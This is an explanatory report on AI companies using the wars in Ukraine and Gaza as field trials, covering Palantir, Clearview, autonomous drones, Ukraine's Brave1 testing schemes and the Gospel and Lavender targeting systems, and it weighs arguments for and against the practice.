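# War zones as field trials for AI companies

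## How a war comes to serve as a trial for AI products

Since 2022, companies that build artificial intelligence for armies have sent much of it straight into wars. Soldiers use it to find targets, steer drones, identify people by their faces and summarise intelligence. In return, the companies get recordings, a selling point and often a contract or an investor, though the results occasionally embarrass them in public.

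In this setting, a field trial is any use of a product in a real conflict that its maker learns from or advertises, even if nobody designed it as a test. The definition is broad because hardly any of these deployments resembles a medical trial, with a protocol, a comparison group and results that must be published. For example, a company that gives software to a government under invasion is running a field trial if its engineers improve the software using what they learn from its use in the war, or if its sales team uses the war to promote it.

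The best-known case began on 1 June 2022, just over three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Alex Karp walked across the border from Poland with five colleagues and drove to Kyiv. Karp is chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. The next day he told President Volodymyr Zelensky that Palantir was ready to open an office in Ukraine and supply software for the country's defence. Bergengruen (2024) reports in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* that Palantir charged Ukraine nothing. Within a year and a half, more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using its products for strikes, mine clearance, war-crimes evidence and school planning. Karp claimed that the software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", but he was selling the product, and it is hard to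 see how an outsider could check his claim.

Bergengruen thinks short-term profit had little to do with it. Palantir wanted to shed its image as a secretive contractor for spies, and Karp told her that the company could do things on the battlefield that it could not do at home. Three weeks before the trip, Fortune (2022) recalled his earlier remark that "bad times are good for Palantir." Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, toured Western capitals and conferences offering the front as a laboratory for new military technology. By late 2023 the Ukrainians had become more selective about whom they let near the front, and a senior Palantir executive said their message was now "you're lucky to be here".

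### The products

Palantir's main military product is data-fusion and targeting software. It combines drone video, satellite and thermal images, radar that works through cloud, and reports from people on the ground into one picture, then gives a commander a set of possible targets and ways to strike them. Palantir told Bergengruen that its models improve with each strike. If so, each strike also helps train them. Ukraine also has its own fusion system, Delta, which began as a volunteer project.

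Autonomy software lets a drone navigate, recognise targets or coordinate with other drones with little human control. Its main use so far is to get around electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of the radio and satellite signals that drones depend on. *General AI*, The Insider's survey of AI used by Ukraine, describes how this works in the Hornet, a drone that destroys itself when it strikes its target. It is made by Perennial Autonomy, the company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. When the Hornet loses the satellite signal, it works out its position from images of the terrain below. Its software compares the camera picture with reference images and looks for details such as a vehicle's size, the black number plates of the Russian military, and painted V and Z marks. It ranks the possible targets, and the operator chooses one and confirms. From 300 to 500 metres, the drone can lock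 on and dive by itself. If the radio link fails, it picks a target and attacks without anyone's confirmation.

Clearview AI, an American company, brought face recognition into the war. Its software matches a photograph of a face against a huge database of pictures from the web. Ukrainian officials said that by early 2024 about 1,500 of them had used it to identify more than 230,000 Russians. Clearview's chief executive told Bergengruen that Ukrainian engineers had made the product "a lot better", which fits the definition of a field trial.

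General language models, the kind behind chatbots, arrived later. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform places them inside military software. An operator asks a question, and the platform returns several possible courses of action with a forecast of the outcome. The models may come from companies with no history in defence, such as Anthropic, whose Claude the US military has used in Venezuela and Iran.

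People can easily overrate how much of the fighting AI does. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, published in late 2024 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that AI at the front was largely experimental and mostly in supporting roles, with nothing yet running fully autonomously. The Hornet has since done so, at least in the moments after its link drops. The rest of the finding matters for what follows, because a product can be used in a war, and appear in the news, long before it makes much difference to the fighting.

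### How a product gets into a war

The quickest way for a company to get its product tried in a war is to give it away. In the first months after the invasion, Ukrainian officials took whatever anyone offered, including cloud and security services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, Clearview's software, and experimental drones and jamming kits from start-ups. "In the beginning there was no process. There was chaos," Fedorov's deputy told Bergengruen. A free licence costs a software company little beyond the wages of the engineers who adapt the product, and a government fighting for survival is in a weak position to negotiate over what the company may learn.

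A company can also give its product to an army and later have that army's allies pay for it. Palantir's earnings data indicated that partner countries had contributed tens of millions to offset its costs in Ukraine. The company then has two customers, the army that uses the product and the allied treasury that pays for it, and the treasury may never see the product in use.

Since July 2025, foreign companies have been able to apply for trials through "Test in Ukraine", a scheme run by Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed platform for defence technology. According to FBC News' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025), a Reuters report, the company sends its product and gives some online training, Ukrainian troops try it out, and the company receives a report. Brave1 accepts drones, loitering munitions (drones that search for a target and destroy themselves in striking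 it), naval drones, electronic-warfare systems and "AI-driven products", among others (Euronews, 2025). By May 2026, hundreds of foreign companies had applied and dozens were running tests, UNITED24 Media reported. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide*, a handbook for American businesses, calls the war "a rare chance to field-test weapons". Of the ways to test products in the war, "Test in Ukraine" comes closest to an ordinary trial, because someone other than the seller writes the report, though the report goes to the seller.

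An existing contract works differently, since it can take a product to war without any decision by its maker. An army that buys software in peacetime takes it along when it goes to war. Companies therefore don't always seek out the crises in which their products are tried. Karp chose to go to Kyiv, but a supplier with a standing contract may learn of a raid from the newspapers. The raid still serves as a trial if the company later learns from it or advertises it.

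Finally, some companies and products start inside the war. After Russia's first incursion in 2014, volunteers wrote Kropyva, an app that sends enemy coordinates to the nearest artillery battery with the aim already calculated. CSIS estimated that 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian artillery units had adopted it. Kropyva contains little or no AI, but systems like it recorded the fighting digitally, and those records later became training data for AI models. Newer start-ups work within a day's drive of their users, their testers and the enemy, and they have no peacetime version of their product to fall back on.

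### One deployment, from delivery to the next cheque

Suppose a forty-person company makes software that lets a cheap drone recognise vehicles. It ships sixty drones to a Ukrainian brigade and trains the crews over video calls. An army at home might take years to accept the product. Palantir's Shyam Sankar told the US Senate's armed services committee that Ukraine's leaders had cut the wait from years and months to weeks and days, and the country's digital ministry had stated that it did not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence. So before the first flight, the company can already show other governments that a ministry let its product in. This begins to improve its regulatory standing, meaning how far governments trust it as a supplier and how tightly they police it.

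When crews fly the drones, some crash, jamming brings down others, and a few hit their targets. Each flight produces battlefield data: video, thermal images, flight records, radio signals and a note of what any strike did. The company gains this data only if the host shares the recordings. People or software then label what each image shows, and the company's engineers train the next version of the model on the annotated data.

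Companies have to update their products quickly. Ukrainian defence executives told CSIS that Russian forces had once needed a month or more to adapt to a new Ukrainian device, and that by 2024 they might need two or three days. A company that relied on quarterly reports would be improving its product against jammers the enemy had already changed, so engineers work from workshops and repair vans close to the front, where they can watch a system fail and fix it on the spot.

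Meanwhile, the company's marketing staff make a video. Deborah Fairlamb, co-founder of a fund that invests in Ukrainian start-ups, told Bergengruen that at a recent European defence conference "no one would even look at a product" without a "Tested in Ukraine" stamp. The company gains reputation at this step even if the results are poor, because three hits out of sixty flights are enough for a good video.

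The company then takes the flight count, the footage and the name of the brigade to a defence ministry or to investors. The Recursive's *British-Ukrainian Pai Defence Raises a Pre-Seed Round* (2026) reports that Pai Defence, a start-up that detects drones, raised €4.58 million in November 2026 and plans to build on data from more than 100,000 flights that it says it has tracked. A company's valuation, the total worth implied by the price investors pay for a share of it, rises if they believe that its record in the war predicts sales outside it. Its standing with governments can also rise again. In January 2024 the White House invited Palantir and a handful of other companies to discuss the technologies in use against Russia. The company spends the new money on more drones, and the sequence starts over.

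This process can fail at any point. The crews may leave the drones in a shed after a week, or the host may keep the recordings. A product that fails in front of journalists can damage its maker's reputation, but the engineers may still get excellent data on why it failed. So a company can make some of the four gains without the others.

### Earlier showrooms

Governments and arms makers tested weapons in other people's wars long before anyone trained an AI model on war data. Hermann Göring, the former commander of the German air force, told the Nuremberg tribunal in 1946 that he had pressed Hitler to help Franco in the Spanish Civil War partly to try out the young Luftwaffe. In the German text on the history-teaching site Lernen aus der Geschichte, he describes sending test detachments of fighters, bombers and anti-aircraft guns to Spain to find out under live fire whether the equipment was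 fit for its purpose. He also rotated the crews to give more men experience.

During the 1991 Gulf War, television viewers watched footage from the noses of guided bombs as the bombs closed in on single buildings, although guided weapons made up less than a tenth of what the American-led coalition dropped. While the war was still on, President George H. W. Bush visited the factory that made the Patriot missile. After the war, the US Army lowered its estimate of how many Iraqi Scud missiles the Patriot had stopped.

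Israeli arms companies have long used their army's experience to sell their products. Israel's defence exports reached a record $14.8 billion in 2024, more than half of it to Europe, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Test in Ukraine*. That total doesn't show how much buyers paid for a combat record and how much for the quality of the equipment. Turkey's Baykar is a clearer example. Azerbaijan used Baykar's TB2 drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020 and posted videos of the strikes online. Orders followed, including one in 2021 from Poland, a NATO member.

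Göring's engineers learned from the Spanish Civil War by reading reports and redesigning parts. Engineers now use combat footage directly to build the next version of an AI model, and they can copy the footage at almost no cost and use it for a different weapon. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Ukraine opened a portal that gives allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone video, with over five terabytes added each day.

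The funding has also changed. States funded the Luftwaffe's trials and, for the most part, the weapons of 1991. Private investors now carry much of the risk and expect a return. Anduril, an American maker of drones and the software that runs them, was already supplying Ukraine when investors valued it at $8.5 billion in December 2022, a figure from The Economist's *AI-wielding tech firms are giving a new shape to modern warfare* (2023). In November 2026 UFORCE, which began in Ukraine and is based in London, raised $700 million at a valuation of $6 billion. In its announcement, covered in Fox and Lion's *London-based UFORCE raises $700 million Series A at $6 billion valuation* (2026), the company cited more than 300,000 combat flights by one of its drone types. Public money is still involved, since the UK's National Wealth Fund co-led the round.

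### The wars and the dispute

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where Russia has been fighting since 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. In early December 2026, European, Ukrainian and American officials were preparing for peace talks (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). In Gaza, Israel fought Hamas after the attack of 7 October 2023, and its army used software to propose targets on a large scale. In January 2026 US forces raided Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro. The United States and Israel also went to war with Iran in 2026.

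Most people who have thought about the practice hold one of three views. Defenders consider it necessary and fair because a country under attack needs the best tools immediately, and its government is entitled to give companies access and data in exchange. Critics reply that the people exposed to the drones and cameras never consented and are being made into test subjects. Sceptics doubt the evidence more than the ethics, and think sellers call a product "combat-proven", meaning that it has worked in war, mostly as marketing.

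## The case that battlefield testing is necessary and fair

Most people who defend field trials have a stake in them. Mykhailo Fedorov, formerly Ukraine's digital minister and now its defence minister, wants weapons and allies. Alex Karp and Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British business, want customers, and investors in Ukrainian companies want a return. Their interests are a reason to check their claims, some of which hold up better than others. Between them, they argue that no test range can reproduce a live enemy, that correcting products quickly saves the lives of people defending their country, that Ukraine has the right to accept field trials in exchange for help, and that its allies also end up safer.

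### What a test range leaves out

Mosley told Bloomberg that "there is no substitute for a real battlefield," according to Scroll.media's *Ukraine has been the R&D lab for AI in a military context*. He said a company can build and test a product in a laboratory and still not know whether it works until it has seen the product in combat.

A test range has no enemy. Engineers can switch on a jammer there, but they know which jammer it is. Russian units choose the frequency, power and timing of their jamming, and can change all three once they notice that a Ukrainian drone is getting through. Camouflage and decoys change in the same way. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers. It concludes that target-recognition models need a continuous supply of new combat data because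 the other side keeps getting better at fooling them.

Testing at the front sometimes exposes problems with the hardware that carries AI software. Occam Industries, a British start-up that writes AI software for drones, came to Ukraine with European-made systems. According to Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026), the software worked in early tests, but the equipment carrying it didn't suit the front line. Brave1 introduced Occam to Ukrainian manufacturers, and by May 2026 the software was on Ukrainian drones headed for the battlefield. Tests at a range in Britain could have shown that the software worked, but they probably wouldn't have shown that the drones were unsuitable.

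Ukraine still uses test ranges, though, and they seem adequate for some products. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* (2026) describes a trial that Brave1 and the defence ministry ran for makers of automatic guidance. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase. A drone that guides itself to the target doesn't need its radio link, so a range can test that stage reasonably well. Mosley's claim is therefore too strong for testing in general, but it is much more convincing for the parts of a product that an enemy is trying to defeat.

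### What delay costs

In UNITED24 Media's *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine* (2026), Karp called the loop in which Ukrainian soldiers report faults and engineers fix them "one of, if not the best, I've ever seen." Defenders of field trials think the speed of this loop matters morally as well as commercially.

CSIS's interviews suggest that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from between six and seven to fewer than one and a half. If a brigade launches 100 drones a day, it would make about 60 fewer hits each day that it waits for such an improvement, or nearly 11,000 fewer over a six-month approval process. On this view, slow testing also leads to casualties, because the Russian guns and soldiers that those drones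 miss go on killing Ukrainians.

The figures come from people who make or use the drones, and the calculation assumes that the fix works. If it doesn't, crews only get useless equipment sooner. But the argument rests on a real shortage of soldiers. Russia has far more than Ukraine, and CSIS found that the Ukrainian military's central aim for technology is to take its own soldiers out of direct combat. Natalia Denikeieva, a deputy minister of digital transformation, said in *Ukraine's defense tech boom needs more than battlefield innovation, deputy minister says* (Laichter, 2026) that Ukrainians had not become innovative "because one day we woke up and decided to be".

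Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, promotes Ukraine to foreign companies as a place to test quickly, where "there's no need to wait months for testing permits" (UNITED24 Media, 2025). Many of those companies then fail to keep up. Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, told Business Insider that makers often update Ukrainian drones every three months, while many Western companies make changes only after extensive testing and review. He could think of just one Western company that was ready to work at Ukraine's pace. The argument from speed therefore supports a Ukrainian workshop that repairs its drones a few miles from the crews much more than a foreign company that takes most of a year to act on a report from the front.

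### The right to make the exchange

Karp's moral argument starts from the failure of everyone else to protect Ukraine. He asked UNITED24 Media whether the world order is strong enough to protect a country that cannot defend itself against a larger power, and answered, "The obvious answer is no." If he is right, outsiders who object to the trials are asking Ukraine to accept worse weapons for the sake of the outsiders' principles, while Ukrainians suffer the consequences. Fedorov is unapologetic about the practice. "It is R&D on the battlefield," he wrote when Ukraine opened its front to foreign companies, according to Prots's *Ukraine invites foreign defense companies to test weapons on the battlefield*.

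The case for allies is that Ukraine's experience will help them fight, or avoid fighting, a war of their own. "No one knows when the war can cross EU borders," Hrytseniuk said, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine Turns Frontlines Into Testbed for Foreign Military Tech*. President Zelensky has called Ukraine's security experience and military expertise "the most sought-after products for dozens of countries worldwide". Buyers' behaviour partly supports him. After Iran launched waves of drones across the Middle East in 2026, foreign interest in Ukrainian interceptor drones surged, and Ukraine signed drone and security deals with NATO and Middle Eastern countries. The US Defense Department asked to test Ukrainian drones and electronic-warfare systems, UNITED24 Media reported. This is good evidence that allies expect to be better prepared. It is harder to establish whether the preparation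 also deters Russia, because nobody can observe a deterred attack.

Anatoly Motkin, president of a non-profit that promotes the region's technology economy, also argued in a piece for the think tank CEPA (2026) that foreign investment brings revenue and jobs to Ukraine's damaged economy and gives early partners privileged access to combat-proven products. He put private venture and angel investment in Ukrainian defence start-ups at more than $105 million in 2025. That is far less than the Ukrainian state spends, so state purchasing has far more influence over what companies build.

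### How a strike becomes an order

That system begins with Delta, the Ukrainian network that gives units a shared picture of the battlefield. When a drone crew hits something, it uploads the video to Delta. We Are The Mighty, an American military-culture site, says that units get no reward without time-stamped, geolocated footage of the impact. Once the system confirms the hit, the unit earns ePoints, a digital currency. Janes reports that units can spend ePoints only in the Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of approved equipment that also takes ordinary money. Orders are delivered to the front. Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market* says that the 3rd Assault Brigade, the first unit to buy drones this way under rules introduced in August 2025, waited six days for delivery.

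The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026) reports that units ordered equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias, roughly $300 million, between January and the spring of 2026. Nearly 95 percent of the units that fly drones had joined the points system by then. The ministry counted more than 151,200 targets hit in March alone. The equipment units order comes on top of what the state supplies centrally, so a unit with no points still gets drones.

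A manufacturer can learn things from these orders that it wouldn't learn from a central contract. A crew that has watched a drone crash is unlikely to spend its points on another, whereas a ministry can go on buying a bad model for a year. Soldiers also review equipment in the Market, according to SOFX, so both the maker and other crews find out about faults. Units used to have trouble learning what was for sale, and UNITED24 Media reports that they can now contact manufacturers and negotiate contracts directly. The Market is one of the better pieces of evidence for defenders of battlefield testing, because the people whose lives depend on a product are choosing it with a limited budget.

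The orders can still mislead a manufacturer. Thousands of soldiers choose the products, but one government funds the purchases, approves the catalogue and decides how many points each kind of target is worth, and it changes those values often. SOFX gives an early rate of six points for killing a soldier and 40 for destroying a tank. By August 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put a tank at eight points and a drone pilot at 25. The next month the government doubled the reward for killing or wounding soldiers and made capturing a soldier worth ten times as much as killing one, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*. Janes later listed 12 points for a casualty but still 40 for a tank, so the published rates don't entirely agree. If the points for tanks were cut, a company that makes anti-tank munitions could lose orders even though its product was as good as before. Its orders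 are also a poor guide to what an army with a different enemy and different priorities would want.

The system also favors units whose results can be filmed. An electronic-warfare unit that turns back ten drones may have saved a platoon, but it has no video of a hit to upload. The ministry has begun to narrow this gap by awarding points for sniper operations and for the mobile teams that shoot down Russia's Shahed drones. Points are also based on hits, regardless of launches, so a drone that needed 1,000 flights for 100 hits would earn the same points as one that needed 150. The cost of replacing wasted drones corrects some of this. The units with the most points are also the most skilled, so a drone that does well in their hands may do worse with an average crew.

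### What "Test in Ukraine" gives each side

The Market mainly serves Ukrainian units and their suppliers, while "Test in Ukraine" is for foreign companies. Brave1's ten priority areas include ground robots, lasers and missiles. According to DSEI Gateway's *'Test in Ukraine' initiative attracts 45 international companies* (2025), applicants must send prices, photographs and video, technical specifications and a description of the product's benefits. Military equipment also needs an import permit from Ukraine's export-control service.

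*Testing opportunities in Ukraine*, a guide for Lithuanian businesses by the country's Innovation Agency, describes two ways for companies to take part. Under "Test Together", a company's staff go to Ukraine and adjust the product during the trial. Under "Leave it to us", the company sends the product and waits for a report, which contains performance analysis and soldiers' comments, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. In return, Ukraine gets an early look at foreign technology, equipment to try and sometimes a partner for its own manufacturers.

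It is less clear who pays for the trials. The company provides the product and the training, and if its equipment is wrecked, the company can donate the remains or ship them home. Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons* reports that when the scheme opened, Brave1 declined to tell Reuters whether there would be other costs. Companies that only need a military range can apply to Iron Range, a separate state service that tests prototypes for free and issues an official expert opinion. Public money now also pays for some of the work. InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026) reports on a competition for teams that pair a Ukrainian company with one from a NATO country. NATO and Brave1 can jointly give each team up to €1 million, and the winners must put their products through "Test in Ukraine".

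Companies want to take part. The scheme drew its first 45 applicants within weeks, from places including Taiwan, Australia and Britain. The German arms maker Diehl was the first to test, with a ground robot at the 3rd Assault Brigade's training ground. In July 2026 Airbus's defence division signed an agreement to test its technology with Ukrainians on the front line and use the results directly in development, as RBC-Ukraine's *Airbus тестуватиме свої технології в Україні* (2026) reports.

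The scheme covers both Diehl's trial and the planned Airbus trials, which are very different. Experienced soldiers at a training ground can give good advice, but nobody there is trying to destroy the robot. The published figures also include applicants and trials under way. The number of products that failed, and the number that Ukrainian units later bought, would be a much better measure of whether the scheme helps Ukraine as much as it helps the companies.

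### Bargaining during an invasion

Critics can say that a government gets a bad bargain when it lets foreign companies learn from its war in exchange for software and drones, even if it agrees to the deal and is better off for it. They can compare it to a drowning man who agrees to pay almost anything for a rope. The comparison was close in the spring of 2022, when Ukrainian officials took whatever anyone offered.

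Defenders reply that Ukraine had more to bargain with than this suggests, and that its position has improved since. Ukrainians built Delta. Karp once said Palantir was responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting, but in 2026 he told UNITED24 Media of the country's targeting system: "Parts of that system are us, but a large part was built by them." Foreign suppliers increasingly have to make their products work with Ukrainian systems. CSIS gives the example of Skydio, an American company whose drones now connect to Delta. Ukraine agreed to let up to 12 British companies train AI on its combat footage, but only inside a Ukrainian platform that the data never leave, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*.

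Ukrainian officials have also become more demanding about what counts as a partnership. Arsen Zhumadilov, the head of Ukraine's defence procurement agency, told Rozouvan, in *Ukrainian partnerships grow as strategic advantage for Europe*, that opening an office in Ukraine was not enough. He wanted companies to build repair facilities and then work with local firms. He can ask for this because companies now value having their products used at the front. A British industry representative told Rozouvan that customers will ask any arms maker whether Ukraine uses its technology, and if not, why not. *Ukraine's defense tech partnerships surge, but many deals stall, new report finds* (Culverwell, 2026) reports at least 180 international partnerships in the sector, a third of them signed in the past year.

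Ukraine's position is still weak in some ways. Its drone makers depend on foreign suppliers for essential components, and Denikeieva called making more of them at home a question of survival. China has banned the sale of key drone parts to Ukraine. Palantir, one of the largest beneficiaries of the war, also helped set up the Brave1 Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies train their models on combat data. Ukraine therefore relies on Palantir for part of the infrastructure that gives it bargaining power.

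The reply is more convincing for recent agreements than for the early ones. Ukraine has expanded the trials even as it has become more selective, which suggests that it would have wanted similar trials even if it had been freer to refuse, though on better terms than it got in 2022. But a government can only bargain for the country as a whole, and the soldiers who fly untested drones and the civilians who live beneath them took no part in the negotiations.

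## The case that it treats people at war as test subjects

Critics of field trials start with the people who took no part in those negotiations. A person under a drone whose makers are still correcting its software cannot count on the protections given to a patient in a drug trial, who must consent, may leave at any time and can expect someone to answer for any harm.

Several complaints follow from this comparison. The people exposed never consented, foreign investors collect much of the gain, and nobody is held accountable when a model is wrong. Sellers also offer tools proven on one population for use on another, and governments come to depend on the companies. These complaints are worth considering separately because some apply fully in Gaza and hardly at all in Ukraine.

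### The Palestine laboratory

The Australian journalist Antony Loewenstein made the best-known version of this argument in *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023). He argues that Israel's long occupation of the West Bank and Gaza has let its arms and surveillance companies develop equipment by using it on people who cannot refuse, and that the companies then use this record to sell abroad. He describes equipment "conveniently tested on occupied Palestinians, then marketed as 'battle-tested'", in a line quoted by Leiden University's *Book Review*.

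In *Why Israel tests its spyware on Palestinians*, Zonszein (2023) describes some of Loewenstein's cases. In occupied Hebron, Israeli soldiers scan Palestinians' faces at checkpoints with a system called Blue Wolf and store the images without consent. Israel first used drones armed with tear-gas canisters in Gaza. Israeli companies have also sold watchtowers for the US border with Mexico and drones that Frontex, the European Union's border agency, has used to monitor refugees. Zonszein, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, finds the main argument persuasive but complains that Loewenstein bases a broad claim about what Palestinians know of these companies on the word of one Palestinian. She also doubts that an "amoral and opportunistic" foreign policy sets Israel apart from other countries.

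Francesca Albanese, the UN's independent expert on the occupied Palestinian territories, made this argument to the Human Rights Council in 2025. *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (Albanese, 2025) says that the occupation and repeated military campaigns have served as testing grounds for air defences, drones, AI targeting tools and the American F-35 fighter. She drew on more than 200 submissions and put her allegations to over 45 of the companies and institutions she names, of which 18 replied. In her remarks to the council, published as *SR on the Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025), she says that Palestinians' "very defencelessness" has made them an "ideal laboratory". Israel's mission in Geneva called her report "legally groundless", according to The Annapurna Express' *UN expert urges arms embargo and trade halt on Israel*.

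To link testing to selling, Albanese cites a LinkedIn post by Israel's defence ministry and Loewenstein's book. These are decent evidence that sellers use the wars in their advertising, but much weaker evidence that anyone measured how the products performed. A critic who accepts "battle-tested" as fact is trusting the seller's advertisement.

### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military built the best-known AI systems in Gaza for its own use. Gospel proposes buildings to strike, and Lavender marks people. The army has been fairly open about Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day.

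Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said that the software scored most of Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said staff had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found the system right about 90 percent of the time, after which commanders approved its wide use. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A companion system called Where's Daddy alerted them when a target entered his home.

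If the 10 percent error rate held across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That rate comes from anonymous officers and a sample that no outsider has seen, so it could be well off in either direction. The estimate also leaves out most of the civilian harm the officers described. They said that in the war's first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so civilians could be killed even when Lavender had identified a militant correctly. The accounts of Gospel include no comparable error rate.

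The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. It gave no error rate of its own. The two sides agree that the software exists and helps to pick out people. They disagree about how much work the analysts did afterwards, which is hard for anyone outside the army to settle.

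Albanese herself writes that the military developed Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. Companies had a supporting role. Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion cloud contract from Israel in 2021, and Albanese reports that they and Microsoft supplied computing and AI services when the army's internal cloud overloaded in October 2023. Microsoft's reputation later suffered because of its Israeli military work. Computer Weekly reports that such cloud platforms underpin the use of the targeting systems. Selling computing power to an army still differs from trying out a targeting product on the army's enemies, though the difference is smaller if the company knows what the army runs on its servers.

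Palantir is the disputed case. Albanese found "reasonable grounds to believe" that it had supplied Israel with software for automated battlefield decisions. Palantir's *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025) denies any involvement in Gospel or Lavender and says the company's work for the defence ministry began only after the attack of 7 October 2023. Palantir added in a separate statement that both systems are older than that partnership. It confirms that it supports Israel in many other programmes but doesn't name them. AFSC's *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a profile by an American Quaker organisation that campaigns against such sales, points out that the denial doesn't rule out involvement in Where's Daddy, though this isn't evidence that Palantir was involved. Albanese also quotes Alex Karp's answer to the accusation that Palantir had killed Palestinians in Gaza: "mostly terrorists, that's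 true".

Gaza is therefore strong evidence that an army will put an error-prone system to lethal use at scale. It is weaker evidence about companies, and the better examples of companies are less famous. Elbit Systems, Israel's largest private arms maker, is in a position to learn from the war every day. It has long supplied drones that fly over Gaza. According to Albanese, it has placed key staff inside the defence ministry, and it won the country's defence prize for 2024.

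### Consent

The absence of consent can't by itself show what is wrong with a field trial, because nobody consents to being shot at with an ordinary rifle either, and the law of war doesn't require armies to ask the enemy's permission. The critics need to show that the trial changed what happened to somebody: that an army used a worse weapon than the one it already had, struck more people, or kept a population under surveillance partly to improve the product.

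On that test, a Russian soldier killed in a Ukrainian trench by a new guidance system has little complaint against the company, because he was already a lawful target. A Ukrainian conscript has a stronger complaint, since he can't refuse to go to the front and may die if an untried drone fails. But he also benefits if the drone works, and units now choose much of their own equipment. Civilians in towns near the front have the strongest complaint. They benefit from their country's defence, but they also live under drones that can choose a target alone when the radio link drops, and nobody asked them about that feature.

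The Palestinians in Hebron have none of the protections of a drug trial. They cannot avoid the checkpoint or leave the database, they did not elect the government that orders the scans, and a better scanner only makes their lives harder. The International Court of Justice found Israel's presence in the occupied territory unlawful in July 2024, so the claim that a legitimate government consented on their behalf also fails. Loewenstein's word "laboratory" fits Ukraine much less well than Hebron, because Ukrainians elected the government that invited the companies in, and that government is defending its territory against an invader.

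The contrast has limits. Israel also defends its own citizens, and it proved its interceptors against rockets fired at its towns, so it is rather odd that Albanese includes air defence among the things tested on Palestinians. Ukraine has run Russians' faces through Clearview's software, and although its government can agree to risks on behalf of Ukrainians, it can't consent for Russians.

### Who gains

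In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz explains why the gains might go to people far from the fighting. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, hoping to sell them for many times the price, and usually have about ten years to return their investors' money. By one estimate that she cites, 6 percent of deals bring in 60 percent of the returns, so a fund pushes all its companies to grow very fast in case one of them is in the 6 percent. The companies raise money every 12 to 18 months and need a higher valuation each time, while the Pentagon has often taken 18 to 24 months to complete a contract. A start-up can't wait that long, and a deployment in somebody else's war gives it something to show investors in the meantime.

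Schwarz argues that this pressure favours overpromising and the early release of flawed products, and that the people "caught in the crosshairs" suffer for the mistakes. In *When War Becomes a Tech Product* (2025), she puts it more bluntly, criticising the treatment of war "as a beta test and failure as progress". Her financial argument is convincing, but her claim about victims is mostly prediction, because her article is about American procurement, lobbying and investors' rhetoric and has almost nothing on what any venture-backed weapon did to anyone. She also allows that armies might benefit from buying some things faster.

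The complaint is less clear-cut in Ukraine, where the people who bear the risk also get some of the benefit, in drones that hit their targets more often. The sale of recordings is harder to defend. In June 2026 the American start-up Enabled Intelligence added Ukrainian drone footage to the library it offers government and commercial customers for training AI. The collection contains over half a million hours of footage (Hubina, 2026). The soldiers who flew those missions and the people they filmed are very unlikely to receive any of the money.

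In Israel's case, critics often point to arms exports. Zonszein quotes Loewenstein's figure of $11.3 billion for 2021, up 55 percent in two years. The total for 2024 was $14.8 billion, and Albanese cites a ranking of Israel as the world's eighth-largest arms exporter over 2020–24. These figures show that Israeli companies sell a great deal and that the Gaza war didn't stop them, but not that the war increased sales. Exports grew by about 31 percent in the three years to 2024, much more slowly than in the two years to 2021, when there was no war on the scale of the one that began in October 2023. European governments were also rearming against Russia and buying from almost everyone. By the defence ministry's count, missiles, rockets and air-defence systems made up nearly half of the 2024 total, and much of that equipment has little to do with the occupation.

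The total is less useful than knowing how much of the money went on surveillance and drones, and whether buyers asked for a record of use in Gaza or the West Bank. The war's effect on profits is easier to see within Israel. The country's military spending rose 65 percent from 2023 to 2024, to $46.5 billion, and Albanese links that rise to a sharp increase in the profits of Elbit and the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries.

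### Selling to the next army

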